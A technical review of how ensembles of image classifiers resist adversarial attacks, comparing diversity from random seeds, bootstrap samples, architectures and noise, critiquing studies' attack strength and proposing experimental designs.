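For MNIST, the base network had two convolutional layers of 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 128 units. For CIFAR-10, it had six convolutional layers (two with 32 filters, then two with 64 and two with 128) and a fully connected layer of 512 units. These networks are small, and a single CIFAR-10 network classified about 80% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.3% for the ResNet18 networks of Ravikumar and colleagues.

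Each of the four ensembles averaged the probabilities from ten members trained with different seeds. In the first, only the seed varied. In the second, some members also had extra filters or an extra convolutional layer. In the third, each member also had its own bootstrap sample. In the fourth, the members were also trained on images with a little Gaussian noise (random variation added to each pixel value).

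The attacker knows all ten members of the ensemble. In half of the attacks she follows the gradient of one member's loss, and in the other half she follows the average gradient over all ten.

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM had a budget of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. BIM took eight steps within smaller budgets of 0.02 and 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 255, the CIFAR-10 budgets are about 7.7 for FGSM and 5.1 for BIM. Because the budgets differ, higher accuracy under BIM than under FGSM does not show that BIM is the weaker method.

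| Accuracy of the ensemble | New seeds | Mixed architectures | Bagging | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 84.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, one member's gradient | 45.4% | 43.4% | 47.9% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, average gradient | 33.0% | 31.4% | 35.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, one member's gradient | 52.3% | 52.6% | 56.2% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, average gradient | 68.3% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 72.8% |
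| MNIST, unaltered | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, FGSM, one member's gradient | 61.0% | 56.8% | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| MNIST, FGSM, average gradient | 45.2% | 46.1% | 57.2% | 70.4% |
| MNIST, BIM, one member's gradient | 65.2% | 66.6% | 70.7% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, BIM, average gradient | 88.8% | 90.8% | 92.3% | 97.7% |

Bagging beat both new seeds and mixed architectures in all eight attack conditions. Its lead over new seeds ranged from 2.5 to 12 percentage points. Mixed architectures did better than new seeds in four conditions and worse in the other four. The noise ensemble was the most accurate under every attack, but it was 7.6 points less accurate than new seeds on unaltered photographs.

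Bagging lost only 0.3 points on unaltered photographs, less than in *Why M Heads are Better than One*.

This ranking is surprising after the transfer results, which gave little reason to expect bootstrap samples to add much to new seeds.

The result for architectures is less surprising, because the designs were so similar. Extra filters also increase a network's capacity as well as making it different. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks transferred less between networks with different seeds as capacity grew, so a wider member may resist attacks better wherever it is used.

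### One ensemble per result

Strauss and colleagues give one accuracy for each condition, with no repeated runs and no error bars. The choice of test images alone probably doesn't explain bagging's lead. With 10,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 33% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The standard error of the difference between the accuracies of two ensembles under attack is about 0.7 points if the errors are independent, and bagging's smallest lead over new seeds was 2.5 points. But this calculation treats the trained networks as fixed. A second set of ten bagged networks would have a somewhat different accuracy, and a single run can't show how different.

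Bagging's wins in eight conditions are also weaker evidence than eight independent wins would be. The accuracies on unaltered images are identical in the FGSM and BIM results, so the same ensembles apparently faced all the attacks. That leaves only two independent comparisons between bagging and new seeds, one for each dataset. If the methods were equally good, bagging would win both a quarter of the time.

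*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) gives some idea of the variation between runs, because it repeated each condition five times. For standard CIFAR-10 ensembles of five or seven members, the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy under attack were about ±1 point or narrower. This is only a rough guide to the ensembles of Strauss and colleagues, which used different networks and faced a different attack. If those ensembles varied as little, bagging's lead on CIFAR-10 was probably real. Its 12-point lead on MNIST is harder to attribute to chance.

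### When the better-informed attack did less damage

FGSM did more damage with the average gradient than with one member's gradient, as we would expect, but BIM did more damage with one member's gradient. Under BIM, the seed ensemble kept 68.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used the average of all ten gradients and 52.3% when she used one. On MNIST the two figures were 88.8% and 65.2%.

An attacker who has all ten gradients can also use just one, and can choose whichever attack works better. The seed ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a fully informed attacker with this budget is therefore at most 52.3%. The 68.3% figure is higher because the search for perturbations was poor.

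Strauss and colleagues were surprised by this result. They suggest that the members' gradients may pull the image towards different local maxima of the loss and block each other in later steps.

Their step size would have made any such blocking costly. Each step was exactly one eighth of the budget, so a pixel reached the edge of the allowed region only if all eight steps moved it in the same direction. If $r$ of the eight steps go the other way, the final change is

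$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{4}\right)\epsilon$$

One reversed step leaves the pixel at 75% of the budget, and two leave it at half, so the attack can end well inside the allowed region without trying stronger perturbations. A longer run with restarts would test the explanation, but Strauss and colleagues used eight steps throughout.

This affects the ranking too. If bagged members have gradients that conflict more often, BIM on the average gradient would stall more often on the bagged ensemble, making it look safer even if just as many shared perturbations existed. This could explain bagging's 3.4-point lead in that condition on CIFAR-10. The FGSM results are better evidence for bagging because FGSM takes only one step, so conflicting gradients can't stall it at later steps. However, FGSM is a weak attack that relies on a linear approximation.

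Strauss and colleagues also report that, for small budgets, they found no attack that made most of the members inaccurate. They count a member as accurate if it does better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time on these tasks, so a member that classified 15% of altered images correctly would count as accurate.

### Stronger members or fewer shared weaknesses

An ensemble can do better under attack because each member is harder to fool or because its members share fewer weaknesses. We need the accuracy of single networks attacked with their own gradients to see how much each reason explains the ranking.

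| Accuracy of a single member | New seeds | Mixed architectures | Bagging | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 17.8% | 16.4% | 18.2% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 11.9% | 11.4% | 12.8% | 30.8% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 37.9% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, BIM | 9.1% | 5.8% | 11.1% | 54.3% |

The noise ensemble shows the problem most clearly. It was 11.4 points more accurate than the bagged ensemble on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with the average gradient, but a single member trained with noise was also 11.4 points more accurate than a single bagged member. The ensemble's whole lead could therefore come from stronger members rather than fewer shared weaknesses. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the noise makes each classifier more robust.

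Bagged members were also slightly harder to fool than members with new seeds, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, while members with mixed architectures were easier to fool in all four comparisons. On MNIST, a single member of the mixed ensemble was 2.7 points less accurate under FGSM than a network from the seed ensemble, yet the mixed ensemble was 0.9 points more accurate than the seed ensemble under FGSM with the average gradient. This is weak evidence that even small changes in design reduced shared weaknesses on MNIST. There is no such evidence on CIFAR-10, where both the single member and the ensemble were about 1.5 points worse.

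Subtracting a single member's accuracy from that of its ensemble seems to be a simple correction. The following figures show this gain for FGSM with the average gradient, both as a difference in accuracy and as a share of the single member's errors.

| Gain of the ensemble over one member | New seeds | Mixed architectures | Bagging | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, percentage points | 15.2 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
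| CIFAR-10, share of errors removed | 19% | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| MNIST, percentage points | 7.3 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| MNIST, share of errors removed | 12% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Bagging has the largest gain on both datasets in percentage points, but noise has the largest as a share of errors. Neither way of correcting for member robustness is well founded in theory, because a change in member robustness doesn't change ensemble robustness by a fixed proportion. If eleven members fail independently, each on half of the inputs, lowering each member's failure rate by one point lowers the failure rate of their vote by about 2.7 points. At that rate, the 2.5-point advantage that bagging's members had on MNIST under FGSM could account for almost 7 of the 12 points by which the bagged ensemble led. The failures in the experiment were surely not independent, so the true contribution is unknown.

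The figures for single members are uncertain because Strauss and colleagues describe them as results for a single classifier and do not say that they averaged over all ten. In the mixed ensemble, one member might not represent the others.

Stronger members can even share more weaknesses. *LOTOS* (2024) reports that lowering the Lipschitz constant of ensemble members, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, made each member more robust. It also made the members less diverse, and attacks transferred between them more often. The noise ensemble could therefore have had more shared weaknesses than the others and still have had the highest accuracy under attack.

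We can tell from the accuracies alone that bagging produced a more robust ensemble in this experiment, but not how much of its advantage came from diversity. To find that out, an experimenter would need to record which members fail on each altered image.

### Later comparisons

A limited search of research papers up to 2026 found no later study that tests new seeds, bootstrap samples and architectures separately under attack. Two studies compare at least two related sources of diversity.

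Andreina and colleagues studied ensembles whose members train on separate machines. Their baseline was a standard ensemble in which every member trains on the full dataset. In a second group, each member had its own disjoint part of the data and its own tuned learning rate, momentum and weight decay, but all members shared an architecture. In a third group, each member also had an architecture chosen at random from a list that included VGG19, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2.

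They attacked with a method that computes perturbations on several substitute networks at once, using a budget of 8 on the 255 scale. The attacker had no access to the members. These are the mean accuracies on CIFAR-10 over three variants of the attack:

| Ensemble | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, full data | 31% | 35% | 37% |
| Separate data and tuning, one architecture | 60% | 70% | 74% |
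| Separate data and tuning, mixed architectures | 66% | 72% | 76% |

Mixed architectures helped by 2 to 6 points in these conditions, though the confidence intervals were several points wide. Andreina and colleagues also ran a regression across all their conditions, which varied the optimizer and learning rate schedule as well, and estimated the benefit at 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.9. They conclude that diverse architectures have little effect. Their evidence is stronger than that from Strauss and colleagues' mixed ensemble because the designs came from different families, although all of those families are convolutional.

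In the regression, independent tuning accounts for about 35 points, but that condition combined several changes. In the seven-member ensemble, each member had only about 7,100 of the 50,000 training images, and no two members shared an image. The ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images was 81%, compared with 94% for the standard ensemble. The gain could come from different data, less data, different training settings or all three together. Andreina and colleagues didn't test separate tuning with the full data, so they couldn't tell these causes apart.

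Another of their results makes different data a less likely explanation. They repeated the experiment with subsets that contained the classes in unequal proportions, which made the members' training sets more distinct. Accuracy under attack changed by less than half a point on average, although the skew was fairly mild. On FashionMNIST, separate data and tuning added only 0.3 points, but the baseline in the regression was already 94%, which left little room for improvement.

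Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, compared three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The first pool varied only the initial weights of a network with one hidden layer. The second added different resamplings of the training data, random distortions of the images and weight decay. The third also varied the architecture, with 16 convolutional networks and four networks of the original design.

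They did not measure the accuracy of a vote. They asked how many different altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a share $q$ of the $M$ networks, and divided by the size of the pool:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_q = \frac{1}{M} \times \text{the smallest number of versions that together fool at least } qM \text{ networks}$$

If one version fools all 20 networks, the score is 0.05. For a majority vote, it matters whether one version can fool 11 of the 20. If one can, $\mathrm{SAR}_{0.55}$ is also 0.05, and the image is jointly vulnerable in the sense defined at the start.

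The pool with mixed architectures scored substantially higher than the other two at a budget of 0.05 and stayed ahead at larger budgets. This is the best result for architecture diversity among the studies that attack several members at once. The search used 40 steps of $\epsilon/16$ and three random starts, which made it stronger than that of Strauss and colleagues.

But the score doesn't separate diversity from member robustness. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assign the maximum score of 1 when no set of altered images can fool the required share of the pool. Twenty identical copies of a network that the attack cannot fool would score 1, the same as 20 networks that each need a different perturbation. Most of the third pool was convolutional, and in the test of shifted digits by Tramèr and colleagues, a convolutional network resisted much better than a fully connected one. Some of the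 third pool's advantage may therefore come from the robustness of its members, especially at the smallest budget.

The second pool can't isolate resampling either, because the distortions and weight decay changed too. The estimates are also upper bounds, because the search may use more versions than necessary. It first attacks all the networks together, removes those it has fooled and then attacks the rest. Even if every individual attack were perfect, it could need up to 3.8 times the minimum number of versions to cover 17 of the 20 networks.

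### A design that would separate the sources

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) attribute a network's decision boundaries to its training data, learning algorithm and random initial weights. A factorial experiment would vary each of these alone and in combination.

The grid for one architecture could have ten bootstrap samples as its rows and ten seeds as its columns. The experimenter trains one network for each cell, 100 in all, and then groups the same networks into ensembles of ten in three ways:

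- Networks from one row share a sample and differ in seed.
- Networks from one column share a seed and differ in sample.
- Networks from one diagonal differ in both, as in ordinary bagging with new seeds. Diagonals that run off one edge of the grid continue from the opposite edge.

Each of the three groupings gives ten ensembles and uses every network exactly once. The average robustness of the members is therefore the same in each grouping, so any difference between the groupings has to come from how the members combine.

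The experimenter would also train ten networks with different seeds on the full data, which divides the effect of bagging into two parts. Let $R$ be the accuracy under attack of an ensemble whose members have different seeds. Then

$$R_{\text{bagging}} - R_{\text{full data}} = \left(R_{\text{bagging}} - R_{\text{one sample}}\right) + \left(R_{\text{one sample}} - R_{\text{full data}}\right)$$

where "one sample" means that all ten members share a bootstrap sample. The first bracket is the benefit of giving the members different samples, and the second is the effect of training on fewer distinct images. Strauss and colleagues measured only the sum.

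Architecture adds a third dimension. With five architectures, five samples and five seeds, the experimenter trains 125 networks and can group them into 25 ensembles of five for each combination of sources. Since she can't vary the architecture without also changing the initial weights, she compares mixed architectures with different seeds against different seeds alone. The experiment also shows whether bagging helps as much when the architectures already differ:

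$$\left(R_{\text{mixed, bagging}} - R_{\text{mixed, one sample}}\right) - \left(R_{\text{same, bagging}} - R_{\text{same, one sample}}\right)$$

A result near zero means the benefits of the two sources are additive. A negative result means the sources partly replace each other, so bagging adds less to an ensemble that already uses several architectures.

Differences in strength between members can still affect the comparison after regrouping. Suppose that an attack never fools three of the five architectures and always fools the other two. Single-architecture ensembles are then right 60% of the time on average, while every mixed ensemble is always right, by three votes to two. A developer who knew which architectures were strong could do just as well by using only one of them. The experimenter should therefore also compare the mixed ensembles with the best single-architecture ensemble, or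 choose architectures of similar strength.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) matched ensemble members by sorting 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models into groups of similar accuracy and drawing the four members of each ensemble from a single group. The mixed ensembles had no special robustness, but they were tested on shifted data, not under attack. An experiment on evasion attacks would also match the models on accuracy under attack.

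The number of combinations grows quickly. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) had 36 architectures, each with standard and adversarial training, which would have given 5,184 pairs of source and target models. It instead used eight sources and sixteen targets, chosen to separate the effects of architecture, training method and capacity. A study of ensembles could likewise use a few contrasting architectures, including at least one convolutional network and one transformer.

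The comparison should test all ensembles on the same images. Katzir and Elovici made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digits and tested them on 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights. For each version, they computed the share of networks that it fooled. The standard deviation of this share averaged 0.02 among versions of the same digit and was 0.18 across all versions of all digits. Testing each ensemble on different images could therefore easily hide the effect of a training method.

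The covariance described in the theory is the variance of this share, which in this experiment was $0.18^2$, or about 0.03. Two networks with different seeds therefore failed together about 3 percentage points more often than if their failures were independent. The attack stopped very close to the boundary of the network it was made on, so a stronger attack could give a different figure.

Repeated training runs are still necessary, and the number of runs matters more for the comparison than the number of test images. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) used five seeds on MNIST and found that the required perturbation size varied less between seeds than between images. If an ensemble's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, five independent runs of each method give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference in mean accuracy. That would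 barely be enough to detect a lead of 2.7 points, the size of bagging's lead on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with the average gradient. Ten runs of each method would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points. Ensembles from one grid share networks, so they are not fully independent runs.

The experimenter would attack every method with the same budgets and enough steps to cross the allowed region more than once. She would attack single members as well as the whole ensemble, since one member's gradient can dominate an average, and count an image as misclassified if any of these attacks succeeds. The BIM results show that using the average attack alone can make an ensemble appear safer than it is. She would also record every member's answer to every altered image, so that she could count shared failures directly. The combining rule seems less important, since Andreina and colleagues found that majority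 voting lowered accuracy under attack by only about one point on CIFAR-10 compared with averaging.

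## Attacks that target the whole ensemble

An attacker who knows every member of the ensemble still has to combine the members' gradients into one direction. The iterative attack of Strauss and colleagues combined them so poorly that it was weaker with all ten gradients than with one.

### Combining the members' gradients

A majority vote has no useful gradient because it changes only when a member switches class. The attacker needs a smooth quantity that rises as the ensemble gets closer to a mistake. If the ensemble averages probabilities, she can use the loss of the averaged probability. Let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to the correct class, and let $J_i = -\log p_i$ be its loss. The gradient of the combined loss is then

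$$\nabla\left[-\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\right)\right] = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla J_i$$

Members that still favour the correct class get the most weight in this sum.

Many attacks instead average the members' losses, whose gradient is the plain average of the members' gradients. This can direct the attack at the wrong members. Suppose that there are two classes and that each member turns a score $z_i$ into a probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. The gradient of its loss is

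$$\nabla J_i = -(1-p_i)\,\nabla z_i$$

A member that the attack has already fooled, with $p_i = 0.01$, then counts 99 times as much as a member with $p_i = 0.99$, if their scores are equally sensitive to the input. The attack therefore keeps lowering $p_i$ for members that already misclassify the input. In the combined loss, the factor is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, so these two members count equally, and an uncertain member with $p_i = 0.5$ counts about 25 times as much as either.

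The attacker can also average the raw scores before turning them into probabilities. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) does this with equally weighted pairs of convolutional networks to make examples that fool other networks. Even with equal weights, one network can have more influence than the other if its scores are much larger.

### One member can dominate

Ravikumar and colleagues noticed that one member's gradient often dominates the average, so they proposed averaging the signs of the gradients instead. For example, if three members have gradients of 10, −1 and −1 for a single pixel, the average gradient is positive even though two of the three are negative, while the average of the signs is negative.

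| Rule | Calculation | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of gradients | $(10 - 1 - 1)/3 \approx 2.67$ | up |
| Average of signs | $(1 - 1 - 1)/3 \approx -0.33$ | down |

Raising the pixel increases the first member's loss and lowers the other two members' losses. If the change is small, the average loss rises. But to defeat a majority vote, an attacker must fool two of the three members. If the first member is already well past its decision boundary, she gains nothing by pushing it further, and lowering the pixel brings the other two closer to a mistake.

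Averaging the signs has the opposite weakness. With gradients of 10, −0.01 and −0.01, it still moves the pixel down, although this hardly affects the two members it is meant to fool. Neither rule is always better, so they have to be compared by experiment.

Ravikumar and colleagues compared the two averages with a rule that changes a pixel only if all the members' gradients have the same sign at that pixel, and another that averages the gradients of only the members that predicted the same class as the ensemble. Averaging the signs worked best, with up to 1.56 times the success rate of the plain average and no extra computation. Its advantage was largest at small budgets, and the other attacks came close to it at a budget of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 8 on the 255 scale.

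The unanimous rule became less effective as the ensemble grew. If gradient signs were independent and random, they would match across three members at 25% of pixels, but across ten members at only 0.2%.

Gradient domination could bias a comparison between sources of diversity. Members that differ only in seed or bootstrap sample probably have gradients of similar size, since they share an architecture and a training recipe. Different architectures may have gradients on very different scales, so an attack that uses the plain average of the gradients may in effect target only one member. An ensemble of mixed architectures could then look safer than a reseeded one even if just as many perturbations would fool most of its members.

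### Diversity or one strong member

Ravikumar and colleagues used their sign-average attack to test ensembles they had built from networks with low transfer rates between them. One ensemble combined three ResNet18s. The first receives full-precision images, and the other two receive images rounded to one bit and two bits per value. The networks vote, and if there is no majority, the ensemble uses the answer of a randomly chosen member.

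At a budget of 0.01, this ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as its full-precision member. It was only 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit member and 1.36 times as robust as the two-bit member. Treating these as ratios of accuracy under attack, we can compare the members with each other:

$$\frac{8.43}{1.30} \approx 6.5, \qquad \frac{8.43}{1.36} \approx 6.2$$

Replacing the full-precision network with the one-bit network alone would therefore give about 6.5 times the robustness, without an ensemble. Adding the other two members increases robustness by a further 30%, and only this increase could be due to combining members. Most of the 8.43-fold gain comes from including members that are hard to fool.

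The remaining gain may not come from diversity either. Three one-bit networks with different seeds might also be more robust than one, and comparing them with the mixed ensemble would show what the mixture adds. The attack also has to approximate the gradient of the rounding step, so it may miss perturbations that would fool the ensemble.

The ensemble does have a practical advantage over its strongest member, the one-bit network, which is much less accurate on unaltered images. Ravikumar and colleagues included the full-precision network to make up for this. They also found that ensembles of up to five networks became more robust as members with low transfer rates were added. This is some evidence that pairwise transfer is useful for choosing members, but the added networks also differed in strength.

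### Combinations of weak defences

The idea that transfer between members limits an ensemble's robustness goes back to He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They asked whether several weak defences make a strong one when the attacker knows all of them. They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that defeats the system, with no fixed limit on its size. Every attack on a combined defence eventually succeeded, so the useful result is how much larger a change each combination required.

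The first defence they attacked, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. The average change needed was:

| System | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

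On MNIST, fooling the combined detector required a 23% larger change than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector seemed weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the rounding step was hard to attack. He et al. ran the search on a network without that step and relied on chance to find images that were still misclassified after rounding. Images that fool the combined detector must produce similar outputs with and without rounding, so most of them probably fool colour reduction too. If so, the figure of 0.945 overstates the strength of colour reduction, because a poor search can make a component look stronger than the system that contains it.

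The second defence is closer to an ensemble with diverse training data. One classifier learns all ten digits, and twenty specialists each learn a subset, chosen based on which digits are most often confused under attack. This changes the training data far more than bootstrap sampling does. The defence's designers assumed that one altered image could not fool the general classifier and all the specialists at once.

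He and colleagues added up the losses of all the classifiers that could output a chosen wrong digit and minimised the sum together with the size of the change to the image. For every image they tested, they found a change that made all of those classifiers agree on the wrong digit. The average change was 2.50, which they report as 81% larger than for a single classifier. This comparison may exaggerate the ensemble's benefit, because the attacks on the single classifier appear to have been allowed to aim at any wrong digit, which is easier than aiming at one chosen in advance.

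They also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently to flag adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Defeating the classifier and all three detectors required an average change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone. Examples made to evade either of two detectors evaded the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added little. The first two differed more from each other, and examples made for one evaded the other only 43% to 51% of the time. The attacker could still evade all three with a small change, as in the earlier example of two linear classifiers at right angles.

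He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one, and judge that the larger changes are still imperceptible. But an increase of 60% or 81% in the required change isn't negligible. If the attacker's changes were limited to a size between the two averages, many images that are vulnerable in the single system would be safe in the combined one. How much this matters depends on how large a change a real attacker can make.

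*ATHENA* (2020) argues that many weak defences can work together. Each member of its ensemble trains on images changed by a different transformation, such as a rotation. *ATHENA* found no set of two or three transformations that worked against every type of attack, but adding members with more varied transformations can make up for the weaknesses of individual members. This argument is good when the attacker uses a fixed method, but weaker when she optimises a single image against all the members, because she can search for any weakness that remains.

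### A transformer with a convolutional network

Few attacks transfer between vision transformers and convolutional networks, so combining the two should give architecture diversity its best chance of working among ordinary image classifiers. Mahmood and colleagues, who measured this low transfer, built an ensemble from a large vision transformer and Big Transfer, a large convolutional network. For each input, the ensemble picks one of the two at random and returns that model's answer.

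Pairwise transfer rates would make this ensemble look fairly safe. On ImageNet, an attack always fooled the transformer, and the resulting images fooled the convolutional network 26.3% of the time. Choosing between them at random would reduce the attack's average success to

$$\frac{100\% + 26.3\%}{2} = 63.15\%$$

Mahmood and colleagues present this calculation in order to show its flaw, which is that the attacker has computed the perturbation on only one member. Their own attack uses both. At each step it follows the sign of a weighted sum,

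$$w_C \nabla J_C + w_T\, \phi \odot \nabla J_T$$

where $J_C$ and $J_T$ are the losses of the convolutional network and the transformer, and $w_C$ and $w_T$ are weights that the attacker chooses. The map $\phi$ estimates how strongly the transformer attends to each part of the image, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the gradient pixel by pixel.

With a budget of about 8 on the 255 scale for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 16 for ImageNet, this attack succeeded 74.0%, 84.4% and 91.8% of the time. We can convert these success rates into a minimum share of jointly vulnerable images. With two members chosen with equal probability, an image that fools only one of them succeeds half the time. If the average success rate is $s$, the share of images on which the attack fools both is therefore at least

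$$2s - 1$$

This gives about 48% for CIFAR-10, 69% for CIFAR-100 and 84% for ImageNet. Perturbations that fooled both members were common, even though attacks on one member rarely fooled the other.

The weights in the sum mattered a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble kept 47.5% accuracy when the attacker weighted the two members equally, but only 26% when she tuned the weights. An attack that always fooled one member and never the other would leave accuracy at 50%, so the equal-weight attack may have been fooling little more than one member. The tuned weights were 0.998 for the transformer and 0.0002 for the convolutional network. Mahmood and colleagues stress that the convolutional network's weight, though tiny, was essential for fooling both.

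Tuning the attack changed measured accuracy by 21.5 points, while the largest gap between seeds, bootstrap samples and architectures in the direct comparison by Strauss and colleagues was 12 points. A researcher who uses one untuned attack can easily mistake a difference in how well the attack works for a difference in diversity.

The same ensemble did much better against attackers who could not compute its gradients. In one test, the attacker had all the training data, labelled it with the ensemble's predictions and trained a substitute transformer on it. The ensemble classified 57% of the resulting attack images correctly, 26.2 points more than a single model. In another test, the attacker adjusted each image using up to 10,000 queries to the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy exceeded a single model's by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet.

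The gain against the query attack may be partly due to random selection. Such an attack changes an image slightly and checks whether the answer changes, but a system that picks a member at random can give different answers to the same image. This makes the search harder even if the members are not especially diverse. Testing two networks that differ only in their seeds, with the same random selection, would show how much of the gain comes from architecture. An attacker could repeat each query to average out the randomness, but she would use up her queries sooner.

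### Choosing a member at random

Random selection needs the computation of only one member for each input, so it is attractive where computing power is limited. Suppose that the system picks member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, independently of the input. Its expected accuracy on an altered image is then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if member $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The members never outvote one that is wrong. If an attacker can fool any one of three members but never two at once, a majority vote is always right, while random selection with equal probabilities is right two thirds of the time.

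Earlier work reported that randomized ensembles were about 15 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack used to get this result, PGD on the average of the members' losses, can miss adversarial perturbations that exist.

One of their proofs uses two linear classifiers that pull in opposite directions. A simple version has a single input value $x$, which starts at 0, and the scores

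$$f_1(x) = 1 + x, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - x$$

where a positive score is correct. With a budget of 2, moving to $x = 2$ fools the second classifier and moving to $x = -2$ fools the first. Either move reduces the expected accuracy to 50%. But at $x = 0$ the two gradients cancel exactly, so an attack that starts there never moves and reports an accuracy of 100%.

A random starting point would let the attack succeed in this example. It did not help against the neural networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested, where ten random restarts left the measured accuracy slightly higher. Restarts find perturbations with a higher average loss, but the average can rise because one member becomes more confidently wrong, without any more members being fooled. Averaging the networks' raw scores instead of their losses made little or no difference.

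An alternative attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often. For each member, it adds a step toward that member's decision boundary that is large enough to fool it, rescales the total perturbation to fit the budget, and keeps the change only if it does not make the ensemble more accurate. For linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC provably finds a perturbation that fools at least one member if one exists, but it may not find the one that fools the most members. For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure many times, treating each network as linear near the current image, and the guarantee no longer holds.

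The main experiments use pairs of networks with the same architecture. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples made against the first. The second network resists attacks on the first very well but has no robustness to attacks on itself. The system picks the first network about 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy under max-norm attacks, which can change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255 for ImageNet and 8 out of 255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

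| Dataset | First network alone, PGD | First network alone, ARC | Random ensemble, PGD on average loss | Random ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The ensemble's accuracy was 14 to 20 points lower under ARC than under the earlier attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the random ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network, but they compare the ensemble under ARC with the single network under PGD. When both are attacked with ARC, the ensemble's deficit on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 5 points to less than 2, and on SVHN the ensemble is 3 points ahead. In the corresponding tests with Euclidean budgets, the ensemble is still behind on all four datasets, by 3.0 to 5.7 points. The earlier gain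 of 15 points was therefore mostly an artifact of a weak attack, but the evidence that random selection increases vulnerability is less uniform than their main comparison implies.

A random ensemble of this kind could be worse than its first member. Even when the first network resists every perturbation of an image, the attacker can still target the second, which the system picks about 10% of the time. The same problem arises whenever a designer adds a weak member to a random ensemble to increase diversity.

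These pairs do not test new seeds, bootstrap samples or different architectures, but the flaw in the attack applies to any ensemble whose members have conflicting gradients. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses, and ARC reduced their accuracy under random selection from 43.4% to 14.9%. The weaker attack by Strauss and colleagues also followed the average gradient, so this analysis supports their suspicion that the members' gradients had blocked each other.

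### How the attacker's knowledge changes the value of each source

If the attacker has only one substitute model, or knows only one member of the ensemble, architecture diversity is the most promising of the three sources, provided that the architectures are as different as a transformer and a convolutional network. A new seed helps less, because attacks usually transfer well between models with the same architecture. The evidence on bootstrap samples is mixed, since their benefit appears small in the transfer experiments but was larger in the direct comparison.

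An attacker can also diversify the substitute models used to develop an attack. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trained a network to generate perturbations against three convolutional architectures at once instead of one. The network's success rate rose by an average of 10% on ImageNet classes it had not trained on, and by 5% on datasets with finer distinctions between classes. Mixed architectures therefore protect an ensemble less when the attacker's substitutes cover the same architecture families.

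Keeping the seeds secret gives little protection if the attacker knows the training procedure. She can train her own networks with the same data and architecture but different seeds, then search for a perturbation that fools as many of them as possible. Her networks come from the same distribution as the ensemble's members, so a perturbation that fools nearly all of a large enough set will probably fool most members too. She can attack an ensemble trained on bootstrap samples the same way if she has the original training set. To imitate an ensemble of different architectures, she also has to know or guess the architectures, so keeping them secret is somewhat more useful than keeping the seeds or samples secret.

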